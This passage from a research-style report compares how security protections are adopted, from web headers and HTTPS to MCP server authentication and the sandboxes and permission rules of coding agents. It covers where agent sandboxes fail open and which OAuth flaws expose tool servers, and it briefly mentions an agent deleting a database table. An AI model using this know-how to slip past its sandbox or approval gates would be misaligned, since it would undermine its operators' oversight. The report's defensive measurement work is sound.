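Trial modes remove that risk, but a site can stay in one indefinitely. With DMARC, a domain's owner publishes a DNS record to tell receiving mail servers what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail the checks on their origin. The owner can ask the servers to reject these messages, treat them as suspicious, or deliver them as usual and only send reports. The last option lets the owner find out whether the company's own newsletters fail the checks before asking servers to block messages that fail.

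Helme's crawler found DMARC records for 398,597 sites, nearly half of those that responded. Of these, 51.4% only monitor, 25.1% ask mail servers to treat forged messages as suspicious, and 23.4% ask mail servers to reject them. So just under 24% of all responding sites ask for action against forged messages.

A single crawl can't show how long a site has been monitoring. Some owners may have started last month, and others may publish the record only because large email providers require it from bulk senders. Roth and colleagues had historical data for CSP's trial mode. Of the 449 sites they found that had tested a policy to restrict scripts, only 130 (29%) ever enforced one. Another 86 enforced only a policy with an easier goal, and 233 enforced none.

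Giving up after a trial can be reasonable, since the trial may have shown that the policy would break the site. The danger is counting the trial as protection, because an approval gate that only logs the actions it would have held won't stop an agent from deleting a table.

### Settings that browsers ignore

Some headers have no effect because browsers no longer support them. Besides the outdated X-XSS-Protection header, Helme found 654 sites sending key pins and 5,872 opting out of FLoC, an advertising technology that Google cancelled in 2022. Most are harmless, but they make a configuration look more complete than it is.

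Other protections have never worked. Clear-Site-Data, the header that deletes a browser's stored data when a user logs out, requires quotation marks around its values. The three most common values in HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, which make up 58% of these headers on mobile pages, are invalid because they lack the quotation marks. The Almanac also found 5,564 pages that put X-Frame-Options, the header that restricts framing, in the body of the page, where browsers ignore it. Another header, meant to control which outside content a page may embed, is set to "unsafe-none" in 86.5% of cases, which has the same effect as not sending it.

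In all these cases the protection fails open, so the page loads as usual and the developer sees nothing wrong. Errors that fail closed seem to be much rarer. Golinelli and colleagues found 598 sites that reused nonces, which breaks nothing a visitor would notice, but only eight whose nonces contained forbidden characters, which makes browsers block the site's own scripts. The two mistakes may not be equally easy to make, but the difference fits Saltzer and Schroeder's second reason for denying access by default.

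### Whether weak policies become strong ones

Defenders of CSP can reply that a weak policy is a first step. A developer who starts with unsafe-inline has at least listed the site's scripts, avoids risking an outage on the first day, and can tighten the rules later. If most sites do this, the 2026 figures reflect an unfinished transition.

Some well-known sites did strengthen their policies in this way. According to Roth and colleagues, Pinterest began enforcing a policy with unsafe-inline in 2014 and added nonces in 2017. Flickr started with unsafe-inline in 2015 and switched to nonces in 2017, after adding and removing them three times.

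The researchers identified 467 sites whose script restrictions were insecure and that never managed to remove the unsafe keywords. By the end of 2018, only 40 sites had a policy that neither included `unsafe-inline` nor allowed scripts from any address. Seven more had tried such a policy but dropped it within days.

Few of the 40 sites whose policies worked properly look like they started with weak policies and improved them. Sixteen were adult sites with identical lists, apparently under common management, and most of them had started with the strict policy. Their operators had first rewritten the code attached to page elements on one site, where it only tracked visitors, and then made the same change on the others. Only three of the remaining sites had any such code on their start pages before they adopted the strict policy, compared with 68% of the 467 sites whose policies stayed weak.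 Success seems to have depended more on how a site was built than on how long its developers had worked on the policy.

Airbnb's record shows how much work it could take to restrict scripts with a Content Security Policy (CSP). Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 and enforced one the following May, but that policy accepted scripts from any encrypted address. Airbnb changed it 222 times over the next two and a half years without removing that permission. A policy with a limited list of approved script sources took effect in January 2018 but lasted only three days. Airbnb introduced a lasting one in March 2018, which then needed almost daily updates. Other sites gave up on CSP, including 79 that had used it for at least a year.

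A site's owner often can't make the necessary changes alone. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Steffens and colleagues on what would happen if sites stopped using unsafe-inline and a related keyword. On 86% of the sites, scripts attached code to page elements while the page was running, which works only with unsafe-inline. Much of a typical page's code comes from advertisers and other outside companies, so the site's developers may have to wait for those companies to rewrite it.

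Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi (2018), in *Semantics-Based Analysis of Content Security Policy Deployment*, likewise concluded that site owners do not regularly update their policies to ban insecure practices. This suggests that sites with weak policies usually keep them.

However, the evidence on individual sites is eight years old, and nonces were new to most developers then. Since then, the share of script-restricting policies that use nonces has risen from about 5% to about 20%. Owners may have repaired old policies, or newer sites may have started with nonces because their software supplies them. Yearly totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would support the idea of a stepping stone.

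Google has probably gone furthest with CSP. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) says cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments for reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and credits the move to CSP. Report URI sells CSP services, and the share may also have fallen because Google paid more for other flaws or fixed its code in other ways. But a drop that large makes it plausible that a strong policy works when a company has the resources to rewrite its applications to fit.

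## What happened when the web changed its defaults or made protections compulsory

The counts so far mostly cover protections that each site's owner had to set up. In five cases, companies or governments with power over many sites or accounts took part of that decision away from the owners. Cloudflare switched on error reports for its customers, Google changed how its Chrome browser treats cookies, and several companies and governments pushed sites to encrypt their connections. Gmail and Yahoo set conditions for companies that send bulk email, and GitHub required many developers to use two-factor login.

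### Cloudflare's default for error reports

Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors, delivering stored copies of pages and filtering out attacks. In June 2026, Helme found 361,366 sites behind Cloudflare, 44% of those that responded. Cloudflare can add a header to all these sites' pages without any work by their owners.

One such header is Report-To, which gives browsers an address for error reports. Cloudflare uses it for Network Error Logging, which makes browsers report failed connections. Helme found Report-To on about 12,000 sites in 2020 and on 289,021 in 2026. Cloudflare's address appears on 279,362 of the 2026 sites, or about 97%.

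Without Cloudflare's address, the 2026 count would be 9,659 sites, or 1.2% of those that responded. That is below the 2020 total, though some of the 2020 sites may have been Cloudflare customers too. Nearly all the growth came from Cloudflare's setting. CSP can also make browsers send error reports, but the site owner has to supply the address, and only 4.8% of sites with a CSP do so.

Error reporting is unusually easy to turn on by default because the same address works for every customer and the header changes nothing a visitor would notice. But it protects very little, since the reports concern failed connections and go to Cloudflare. A CSP that restricts scripts is harder to set by default because it has to fit the scripts on each page, which Cloudflare doesn't write.

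A company that also writes the site's code can go further. HTTP Archive's Web Almanac found a CSP on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder and on nearly all LiveJournal blogs, compared with 22% of sites overall. It doesn't report how strict those policies are, and one weak policy copied to every customer's site would produce the same percentages.

### Chrome's default for cookies

A cookie is text that a site stores in a visitor's browser, which the browser sends back with later requests. After the visitor logs in, the cookie identifies them to the site. When a malicious page submits a bank's transfer form, as in the Fetch Metadata example, the browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the request looks as if the customer made it. Security researchers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

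In 2016 Google added a cookie setting called SameSite to Chrome, with three values:

- **Strict:** the browser never sends the cookie with a request that another site started.
- **Lax:** the browser sends the cookie when the visitor follows a link to the site, but not when another site submits a form that sends data or loads the site inside a frame.
- **None:** the browser sends the cookie in all these cases, as browsers had always done.

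The SameSite setting controls whether a browser sends a cookie with requests that come from other sites. At first, browsers treated cookies without the setting as None, which allows this, so the protection was opt-in. In 2020 Google made Chrome treat such cookies as Lax, which withholds them from most of those requests. A site owner who needs the old behaviour can still choose None, but then has to restrict the cookie to encrypted connections.

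Google's *SameSite Updates* (2021) records how slowly the company introduced the change. In October 2019 it switched on the new default for half the users of Chrome's two earliest test versions. After complaints from users and business customers, it delayed the wider beta test by one version and gave companies a setting to restore the old behaviour on their own computers. A limited group of ordinary users got the new default in February 2020, and Google enlarged the group twice in March. On 3 April it reversed the change because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It resumed the rollout on 14 July and extended it to all users from 11 August.

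Google also left a gap on purpose to keep some login systems working. For two minutes after a site sets a cookie without the SameSite setting, Chrome still sends it with forms submitted from other sites.

Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *The State of the SameSite*, used headers saved by the Internet Archive to follow 500,000 popular sites from June 2019 to March 2021. The number of sites using SameSite rose by 204% around the first launch and 19% around the second, then grew much more slowly. By March 2021, 18.94% of sites had set one of its three values, and 80.7% had set no value.

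Once Chrome's default had changed, site owners who did nothing got Lax, and the main reason to set a value was to get a different one. Uptake of 18.94% after five years is therefore not as poor a result as it would be for an opt-in control. Of the 81,496 sites that had chosen a value, 61,002 chose Lax, which Chrome would mostly have applied anyway. Another 18,640 chose None, which switched the protection off, and only 1,854 chose Strict. Among the thousand most popular sites, None was the most common choice, at 18%.

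HTTP Archive's *Cookies*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, shows how much the default contributes by reporting the SameSite values on cookies that sites set for their own visitors. When a cookie has no SameSite value, Chrome treats it as Lax, while Firefox still treats it as None.

| Value the site wrote | Share of sites' own cookies (desktop) | Treatment in Chrome | Treatment in Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
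| Nothing | 66% | Lax | None |
| Lax | 19% | Lax | Lax |
| Strict | 3% | Strict | Strict |
| None | 11% | None | None |

SameSite therefore restricts 88% of these cookies in Chrome but only 22% in Firefox. The sites and their cookies are the same in both browsers, so the 66-point gap comes entirely from the browser's default, not from free tools or outside pressure. The figures count cookies rather than logins, and many of the most common cookies only gather visitor statistics, so the share of logins that the default protects could be higher or lower.

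### What the cookie default broke and what it missed

To see what the change broke, Khodayari and Pellegrino picked 633 requests from 211 popular sites. Each request relied on sending a cookie with no SameSite value from one site to another. In February 2021, after the second launch, they found that developers had repaired 513 of the requests. The other 120, or 19%, no longer worked.

| Function | Requests | Still broken |
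|---|---|---|
| Advertising and tracking | 374 | 93 |
| Login through another service | 81 | 1 |
| Social media buttons | 76 | 11 |
| Live chat | 62 | 8 |
| Other | 40 | 7 |

Developers had repaired nearly every login but only three-quarters of the advertising requests. Users complain within minutes when a login fails, but few would report a missing advertisement. The high repair rate contrasts with CSP, where developers left unsafe settings in place for years. Chrome's change broke sites that weren't ready, whereas a site with a weak CSP works normally.

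Chrome's default, Lax, also leaves some attacks possible. It allows cookies on requests that follow a link, on the assumption that these requests only fetch a page. But on the thousand most popular sites, 10.3% of the requests that changed something on the server worked this way. Researchers tested 264 of these requests and could forge seven.

Attackers can also exploit the two-minute exception. Suppose someone uses their Google account to log in to a shop. A malicious page can open the shop's login in a new window, and Google confirms the visitor's identity without a prompt. The shop then sets a new cookie, and for two minutes the malicious page can submit forms to the shop in the visitor's name. Khodayari and Pellegrino found six login services that attackers could use this way, and 49% of the 10,000 most popular sites relied on at least one.

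Software for building websites can also undo the default. The researchers examined five popular frameworks for each of five programming languages and found that 24% could weaken the browser's protection when a developer set a cookie in the ordinary way. A developer using one of these frameworks might never learn that it had overridden the browser's default.

### Why Firefox and Safari did not follow

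In 2020, Mozilla tried the same default on about half the users of Firefox's beta version. ITPro's *Gov.uk site among those broken by Firefox cookie changes* reported that Mozilla contacted the owners of sites it had found broken, but considered the web too big to handle case by case. Mozilla made Lax the default again for Firefox 96, then reversed the change and later abandoned it. In the discussion under a bug report by baku, *[meta] Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a developer said the change had caused "too much web breakage" and that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025.

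A Mozilla engineer whom Willison (2024) quoted said the default risked breaking many websites without the two-minute exception, but many of the attacks would remain possible with it. Mozilla was already working on Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits, and considered it a better solution. The 22% for Firefox therefore covers only the SameSite setting, not the browser's other protections.

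Apple made SameSite=Lax the default for cookies in iOS 18, its iPhone software released in September 2024. Apple engineer Wolfe (2024) confirmed in *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior* that the change was intentional. But some apps that store login cookies in the phone's browser relied on the old default, and Apple's programming interface offered them only Lax and Strict. A developer reported the problem before the release in *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None* (Chon, 2024), and others later described failures across several customers. Within weeks, Apple restored the old default in iOS 18.0.1.

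Chrome's change survived partly because developers could fix a broken site by setting SameSite=None. The developers who complained to Apple knew what their apps needed but had no way to request it, so Apple had to withdraw the protection for everyone.

### The move to HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. Without it, anyone on the same network can read a page or change it on the way. In August 2015, Helme found that 62,043 sites redirected visitors to HTTPS, less than 7% of those that responded. The number rose to 528,498 by March 2020 and to 658,038, or 80%, by June 2026.

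The change was even faster when measured by page loads. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome used HTTPS for roughly 30–45% of page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The share has barely changed since then.

At least four things pushed sites towards HTTPS during those five years:

- Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service that opened to the public in late 2015, let owners obtain and renew certificates automatically.
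- The US government told its agencies in 2015 to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016.
- Browser makers began to reserve some features, such as finding a visitor's location, for encrypted pages.
- Chrome labelled more and more unencrypted pages "Not Secure", and from 2018 it labelled all of them.

Because these changes overlapped, we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed. HTTP Archive's Web Almanac found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of sites in 2025, so free certificates clearly mattered. But some of those sites' owners would have paid for a certificate if they had to, and some might never have wanted one without the browser's label.

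HSTS is also free, and a site that already uses HTTPS throughout can turn it on with one line of configuration. Yet most sites that redirect to HTTPS don't send it. No browser labels a site "Not Secure" for leaving out HSTS, and no popular feature depends on it. Free certificates alone, then, would probably not have brought HTTPS to 80% of sites. The comparison is rough, though, because a mistake with HSTS can lock visitors out, which may also deter sites from using it.

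Google then turned to the page loads that remained unencrypted. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the "Not Secure" label wasn't enough. Users often overlook it, and it appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. Many sites also use HTTP only briefly before redirecting to HTTPS, which gives attackers a chance to intervene but leaves no time to show the label.

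Chrome's alternative is a setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". The browser tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, asks the user before it connects without encryption. Google took four years to move this setting from opt-in to on by default.

| Date | Who got the warning |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Users who switched it on |
| 2024 | The same, with a new option to skip private addresses |
| 2025 | A small share of all users, as a trial |
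| April 2026 (planned) | More than a billion users who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection |
| October 2026 | All users, unless they switch it off |

Google put most of its work into making the warning rare. It left private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, out of the default. These addresses account for the largest part of the remaining unencrypted traffic, and their owners can't easily get certificates. Excluding them from the count raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for an unencrypted site that the user visits regularly. In the trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

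Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. According to Thompson and colleagues, many of them wouldn't find it especially hard to switch to HTTPS but had never considered it. If so, neither free certificates nor a decade of labels had led them to consider switching.

On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio and colleagues announced that the warning was now on by default for all users, meeting the October target Google had set a year earlier. It's too soon to measure the effect on websites. As a baseline, Helme's June crawl found about 161,000 responding sites that didn't redirect to HTTPS, though some may offer HTTPS to visitors who ask for it.

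Google changed the cookie default while few sites used the setting, because people would notice the new default only where it broke something. But the warning about unencrypted pages interrupts people, and in 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, it would have appeared many times a day. Google could turn it on for everyone only after other measures had made unencrypted pages rare.

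### Email rules for bulk senders

Email providers can put more pressure on senders than a browser warning puts on websites, because they can refuse to deliver a message. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced authentication rules for bulk senders, to take effect from February 2024. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must use two methods that let Gmail check where a message came from, and must publish a DMARC record. Google first delayed some messages that broke the rules, then began rejecting a share of them in April 2024.

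Gmail's rules accept a DMARC record that only monitors, even though the domain owner hasn't asked anyone to block forged messages. About half of the records in Helme's crawl are of this kind. So a compulsory rule can get senders to take the step the provider checks without getting them to choose the stronger setting that would protect their domain.

It is unclear how many owners published a record because of the rules. Helme first counted DMARC in 2026, so the series has no figure from before the change. Many of the sites with a record probably send too little email for the rules to apply to them, and owners could have had other reasons for publishing one, such as a customer's demand or an earlier attack.

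### Compulsory two-factor login at GitHub

GitHub hosts code for millions of software projects. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can add malicious code to a program that thousands of companies use. Two-factor login makes accounts harder to take over by requiring something besides the password, such as a code from the developer's phone.

GitHub offered free two-factor login for years before requiring it. In May 2022, 16.5% of active GitHub users had switched it on, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). At npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, the share was 6.44%. These figures show roughly how many people who work with software every day adopted a free, well-known protection when it was optional.

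*Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes how GitHub planned to introduce its two-factor authentication requirement. The company divided developers into groups and gave priority to people whose accounts could do the most damage, such as administrators and contributors to critical projects. After each group, it planned to check how many people had enrolled, been locked out or asked for help, and then adjust the next group's size and timing.

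Each developer went through the same steps:

1. About 45 days before the deadline, GitHub sent an email with instructions, followed by reminders.
2. After the deadline, it asked the developer to enrol at the first visit each day. The developer could postpone this for up to a week, which began only at the first login after the deadline, so nobody came back from a holiday to a locked account.
3. After that week, the developer couldn't use GitHub's features without enrolling.
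4. Twenty-eight days after enrolment, GitHub asked the developer to confirm that the second factor still worked.

GitHub phased in its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement from March 2023. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (GitHub, 2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled. Anyone who missed the deadline lost access, so the remaining 5% or so could not keep using their accounts without 2FA. Some may have abandoned their accounts, and others may have enrolled later when they needed them.

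Among all active contributors, two-factor login rose by 54%. This effect is much smaller because the group includes people the rule didn't cover, such as those who only comment on other people's projects. If the share using it had started at 16.5%, a 54% rise would have brought it to about 25%. This estimate is rough because the two reports cover slightly different groups, but it shows that a rule with a 95% success rate can leave far fewer than 95% of users protected.

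The rule's effect is easier to separate from the effect of free tools here than for HTTPS, because GitHub's tool was free both before and after the rule. But GitHub also improved the enrolment pages at the same time and introduced passkeys, which let people log in with, for example, a fingerprint. The developers it chose were probably more committed to the site than the average user, and it doesn't report how many of them would have enrolled without a deadline. Even so, better pages and a more committed group seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 16.5% and 95%.

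The preparation seems to have helped. GitHub received a third fewer requests for help with two-factor login, although many more people were using it. It also reports that the 28-day check helped 25% of users to correct a mistake or replace a lost factor before it locked them out. GitHub doesn't make clear whether this means a quarter of everyone who enrolled. If it does, many of the new set-ups were faulty within a month, which enrolment counts alone would not have shown.

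GitHub published no figures on how many account takeovers the rule prevented. Two-factor authentication also protects only the login itself. Developers' programs often use access tokens, which work like stored passwords and usually don't require a second factor, so an attacker who steals one can avoid the check. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 used stolen tokens this way and, according to HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, reportedly compromised more than 1,000 npm packages.

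## Authentication, sandboxes and permission rules in agent software

GitHub could make two-factor login compulsory because every developer used its login page. MCP has no central login, so whoever runs a tool server decides whether callers must identify themselves. In 2026, researchers published the first large counts of those decisions, along with studies of the sandboxes and permission rules in coding agents.

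### What the MCP specification requires

A local tool server is a program that the host starts on the user's own machine, where other computers normally can't reach it. A remote tool server takes requests over the internet, and its operator can handle unknown callers in three ways:

- **Open access:** the server runs calls from anyone who knows its address.
- **Static key:** the operator creates a long secret, and the host sends it with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use the server until the operator replaces it.
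- **OAuth:** the user logs in and grants the host limited access, without giving it a password.

If the company database from the earlier example used OAuth, a connection would go like this:

1. The host sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a login service and the permission needed, such as reading tables.
2. The host opens the login page in a browser, where the developer logs in and approves the request.
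3. The login service sends the host a one-time code, which the host exchanges for an access token. The host has to prove that it started this login, so a thief can't use the code alone.
4. The host sends the token with every call. The server checks that the token was meant for this server and covers the action.

If the model then tries to delete "orders_old", the server can refuse because the token only covers reading. The host would have to ask the developer for wider permission. PocketOS lacked such a narrow token, according to its founder.

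None of this is compulsory. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July.

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| OPTIONAL | Having any authorization |
| SHOULD | Following the OAuth procedure, if a remote server supports authorization |
| MUST | Within that procedure, checking that each token is valid and was issued for this server |

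Local servers should not use the procedure and should take their credentials from the machine they run on. An open remote server breaks none of the rules in the table, but it may still break the specification's separate requirement that tool servers have proper access controls. That requirement doesn't mention OAuth.

OAuth on a tool server is an opt-in control. Authorization is optional in the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), in the current November 2025 version and in the later draft. The strict rules apply only to operators who have chosen to use OAuth. Some researchers describe the rules as stricter than they are. For example, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) states that the June 2025 version made OAuth mandatory for all hosted servers.

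### How many tool servers require credentials

The largest count comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered as a tool server would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

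Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, 2,312 (29%) used static keys and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. About 59% required some credential, nearly three times the share of websites that send a CSP. That may be because a missing login exposes the operator's own data, whereas a missing CSP mostly puts visitors at risk.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of the 414 tool servers tested for security flaws (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla scanned for servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources such as MCP directories and code repositories. He confirmed 640 servers, including the 414 he tested.

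The 91.8% of servers without OAuth include some that check their callers with static keys, so the figure doesn't support the label "unauthenticated", which Padilla's paper sometimes uses. His method also excluded many servers that use OAuth. He confirmed a server only if it answered the opening message successfully, and servers that require a login at that point return an error. The tested group therefore consisted mostly of servers that let strangers at least begin a connection.

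| Share of servers | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Without OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Without any credential | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

The 22.8% comes from the only scan in which Padilla counted servers whose tools anyone could call. His selection should have raised this share too, yet it is lower than Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%. The gap may arise because the two studies took their candidates from different places, and because a server can accept the opening message from anyone but still require a key to run a tool. Zhou and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for servers visible on the internet, because their sample is larger and didn't exclude servers that require a login.

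### What the open servers expose

An open server isn't always a mistake. One that offers public weather data, for example, may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and its operator had forgotten to add a login. Anyone who connected could get more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

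Many of the servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Only nine of the 41 he rated critical (22%) had disappeared. Critical servers seem to last longer, though the sample is small and some of the nine may only have moved to a new address.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. He identified them from their names and descriptions, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some may run inside a sandbox that limits the damage, so the count doesn't show how many machines an attacker could take over.

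### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

OAuth has many steps, and an operator can get any of them wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, for a total of 325. They wrote that many of these flaws could leak sensitive data or let an attacker take over an account.

The most common problems involved dynamic client registration and affected 96.6% of the servers tested. A login service normally lets only registered programs ask users for access. Dynamic registration lets a program register itself, which is convenient because people connect to tool servers from many different hosts. But an attacker can also register a program, and if the service doesn't check where it sends the one-time code, the attacker can supply their own address, trick a user into opening the login link and receive the user's code.

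These results don't carry over to all 2,428 OAuth servers. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, which partly explains why flaws in that feature were so common. They began with 1,118 such servers but had to drop most of them, including 316 that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls and that may well be better protected. Even so, flaws in all 119 servers tested are a poor result, similar to that of CSP, which most sites that turned it on had set up badly.

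The July 2026 version of the specification keeps dynamic registration only for older login services and recommends that a host identify itself through a file at a web address it controls. It also recommends a check against confusing one login service with another, which its editors expect to make a requirement. These changes may reduce mistakes among operators who use OAuth, but they don't help the 40.55% of servers that are open.

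### Hosting platforms that add the login

Smithery, a commercial directory and host of tool servers, puts a shared login service in front of every server it hosts, so the operators of those servers don't have to set up OAuth themselves. Sohail compared these servers with those in the official MCP registry, none of which ran on Smithery.

| | Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 150 | 29 |
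| Reachable | 56 | 20 |
| Required a login | 53 | 10 |
| Open | 0 | 7 (35%) |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 |

The 35% figure comes from seven of 20 servers. If the 20 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the platforms, because if hosting made no difference, the probability of all seven open servers being outside Smithery would be about 1 in 28,000.

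Sohail acknowledges that the comparison can't show that the platform caused the difference, because careful operators may be more likely to choose Smithery. But the shared login covers careless operators too, so self-selection isn't needed to explain the absence of open servers there. It is unknown how many of Smithery's customers would have left their servers open elsewhere. The paper's measurement dates from June 2025, when MCP was much less widely used.

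Padilla blames the open servers in his scans on the opposite default. He says the quickest way to create a tool server with MCP's own software produces a remote server with no authentication. The designers first had local servers in mind, which the operating system already separates from the network. A developer who follows the standard instructions and then puts the server on a public hosting service leaves it open without deciding to.

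A shared login also has a drawback. If Smithery made one of the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found, it would affect all its customers at once, though a single fix by Smithery would correct it for all of them.

### How sandboxes contain an agent's commands

Authentication on a tool server doesn't limit the commands that a coding agent runs on the developer's computer. For example, a project's tests might include one from an outside library that reads the developer's secret keys and sends them to a stranger. If the agent runs that test without a sandbox, the test has the same access as the developer, so the theft succeeds.

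In an operating-system sandbox, the host starts each command under restrictions that the operating system enforces. On Linux, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, makes the whole disk read-only except for chosen folders and cuts the command off from the network. The test could still read the keys, but it couldn't send them anywhere unless the developer had allowed network access for some other reason.

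A container goes further by giving the command a separate set of files. The test can't read the keys unless somebody has put them in the container. But a container takes more work to set up, because it also needs every program and file that the project depends on.

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined how 70 publicly available agent projects isolate the commands they run. AI agents helped search the code, and people checked the results.

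| Isolation | Share of projects | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Commands run directly on the machine |
| Separate process | 45% | Commands run as separate programs, with basic limits |
| Container | 31% | Commands get their own files and network settings |
| WebAssembly | 7% | Code can use only the abilities it is given |

A separate process can stop a faulty command from crashing the agent, but by itself it doesn't keep the command away from the developer's files. Isolation was absent or weak in 62% of the projects. Wei also found no record of security events in 40% of the projects and only basic text logs in another 35%. In 5%, the logs were designed so that changes to them could be detected.

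Wei also reports that every project with containers had a system for setting safety policies, compared with 23% of the others. This would suggest that developers who take one precaution tend to take several, as with Fetch Metadata and CSP. However, Wei puts the share of projects with both features at 89%, which is impossible if only 31% use containers, so this part of the analysis needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

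The survey gives small projects and widely used products equal weight, and it describes what the software can do rather than what is turned on by default. For example, it labels Claude Code's safety design "Enterprise", although Claude Code's sandbox is off until a developer enables it.

### The defaults of three coding agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Three of them, including the open-source agent OpenCode, show how much their defaults differ.

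| Agent | Operating-system sandbox | What happens after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On by default | Commands can usually write only in the project folder and have no network access |
| Claude Code | Opt-in | Commands run outside the sandbox, many of them after an approval prompt |
| OpenCode | None | Most actions in the project folder run without a prompt, but leaving the folder requires one |

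The companies' documentation agrees with the source code comparison on Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI describes the Codex sandbox as on by default, with network access off. Anthropic tells developers to turn on Claude Code's sandbox with a command or a setting. For OpenCode, the source code comparison is the only evidence here. It also found a second version of OpenCode's permission system, under development alongside the first, that denies actions by default.

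Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If a user has enabled it but a required program is missing or the operating system isn't supported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has set it to stop instead. Enabling the sandbox therefore doesn't guarantee effective coverage.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP tool servers or the built-in tools. Developers who want one boundary around everything have to run the whole program in a container or similar environment.

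Organisations can require their developers to use a sandbox. Claude Code has managed settings that enforce the sandbox for everyone in a company. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration that allows only two modes, both inside the sandbox. These controls are still opt-in for the organisation, which has to know about the settings and use them.

Barbaste and colleagues found that building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but some of the largest agents they studied had none, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between products. Hermes, one of these large agents, can run its commands in an outside container instead. On the user's own machine, it relies on rules, including a short list of destructive commands that it blocks even if the user has turned off approvals. The makers of Pi, a deliberately small agent, left out a sandbox on principle, arguing that a partial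 one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

That is a fair warning about partial protection but a weaker reason for offering no protection. Pi's built-in tools run with all the user's permissions, and users who want isolation have to add it themselves. Anthropic has published its sandbox code for other developers to use, so a small project no longer has to write its own sandbox.

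### Permission rules in configuration files

A sandbox limits what any command can access, while permission rules control which commands may run. In Codex, a rule can allow "git status", which only shows changes to a project, and require approval for "git push", which sends them to a server. Whoever writes a rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. This can catch some mistakes before the rule is used, but only those the examples cover.

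OpenCode's "always allow" button is more carefully designed than most. OpenCode breaks each command into its parts and uses a list of about 130 entries to decide how much of the command to approve. A user who chooses "always allow" for one "git commit" also approves later commits, but not every git command.

Such rules help only if people write them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports a search of 10,008 public GitHub repositories for files that configure coding agents. These files mostly contain plain-language instructions, such as how to name variables or run tests. The paper compares them with workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing new code. A workflow file can state what its job may do, for example read the code but not change it.

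| Type of file | Files | With declared permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration | 6,145 | 31 | 0.5% |
| GitHub Actions workflow | 24,436 | 8,158 | 33.4% |

The first share is based on 31 files. Agent formats have no common way to declare permissions, so Madatha's program searched for likely patterns. It found 37 matches, and he rejected six as errors. He doesn't know how many declarations the program missed. He calls the result indicative and proposes a product of his own to fill the gap. Even if the program had missed nine out of ten declarations, the share would be only about 5%.

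A bigger problem is that the two kinds of file serve different purposes. Developers are supposed to declare a job's permissions in a workflow file, but a coding agent's permissions often belong elsewhere. For example, when a developer chooses a sandbox mode in Claude Code, the software saves that choice in a file that it keeps out of the shared repository. Settings that apply to all of a developer's projects are in the developer's home folder, and a company's managed settings can also be stored outside the repository. Madatha's search couldn't find any of these settings. His figures show that developers rarely share permission rules along with their code, but they don't show that 99.5% of agents run without such rules.

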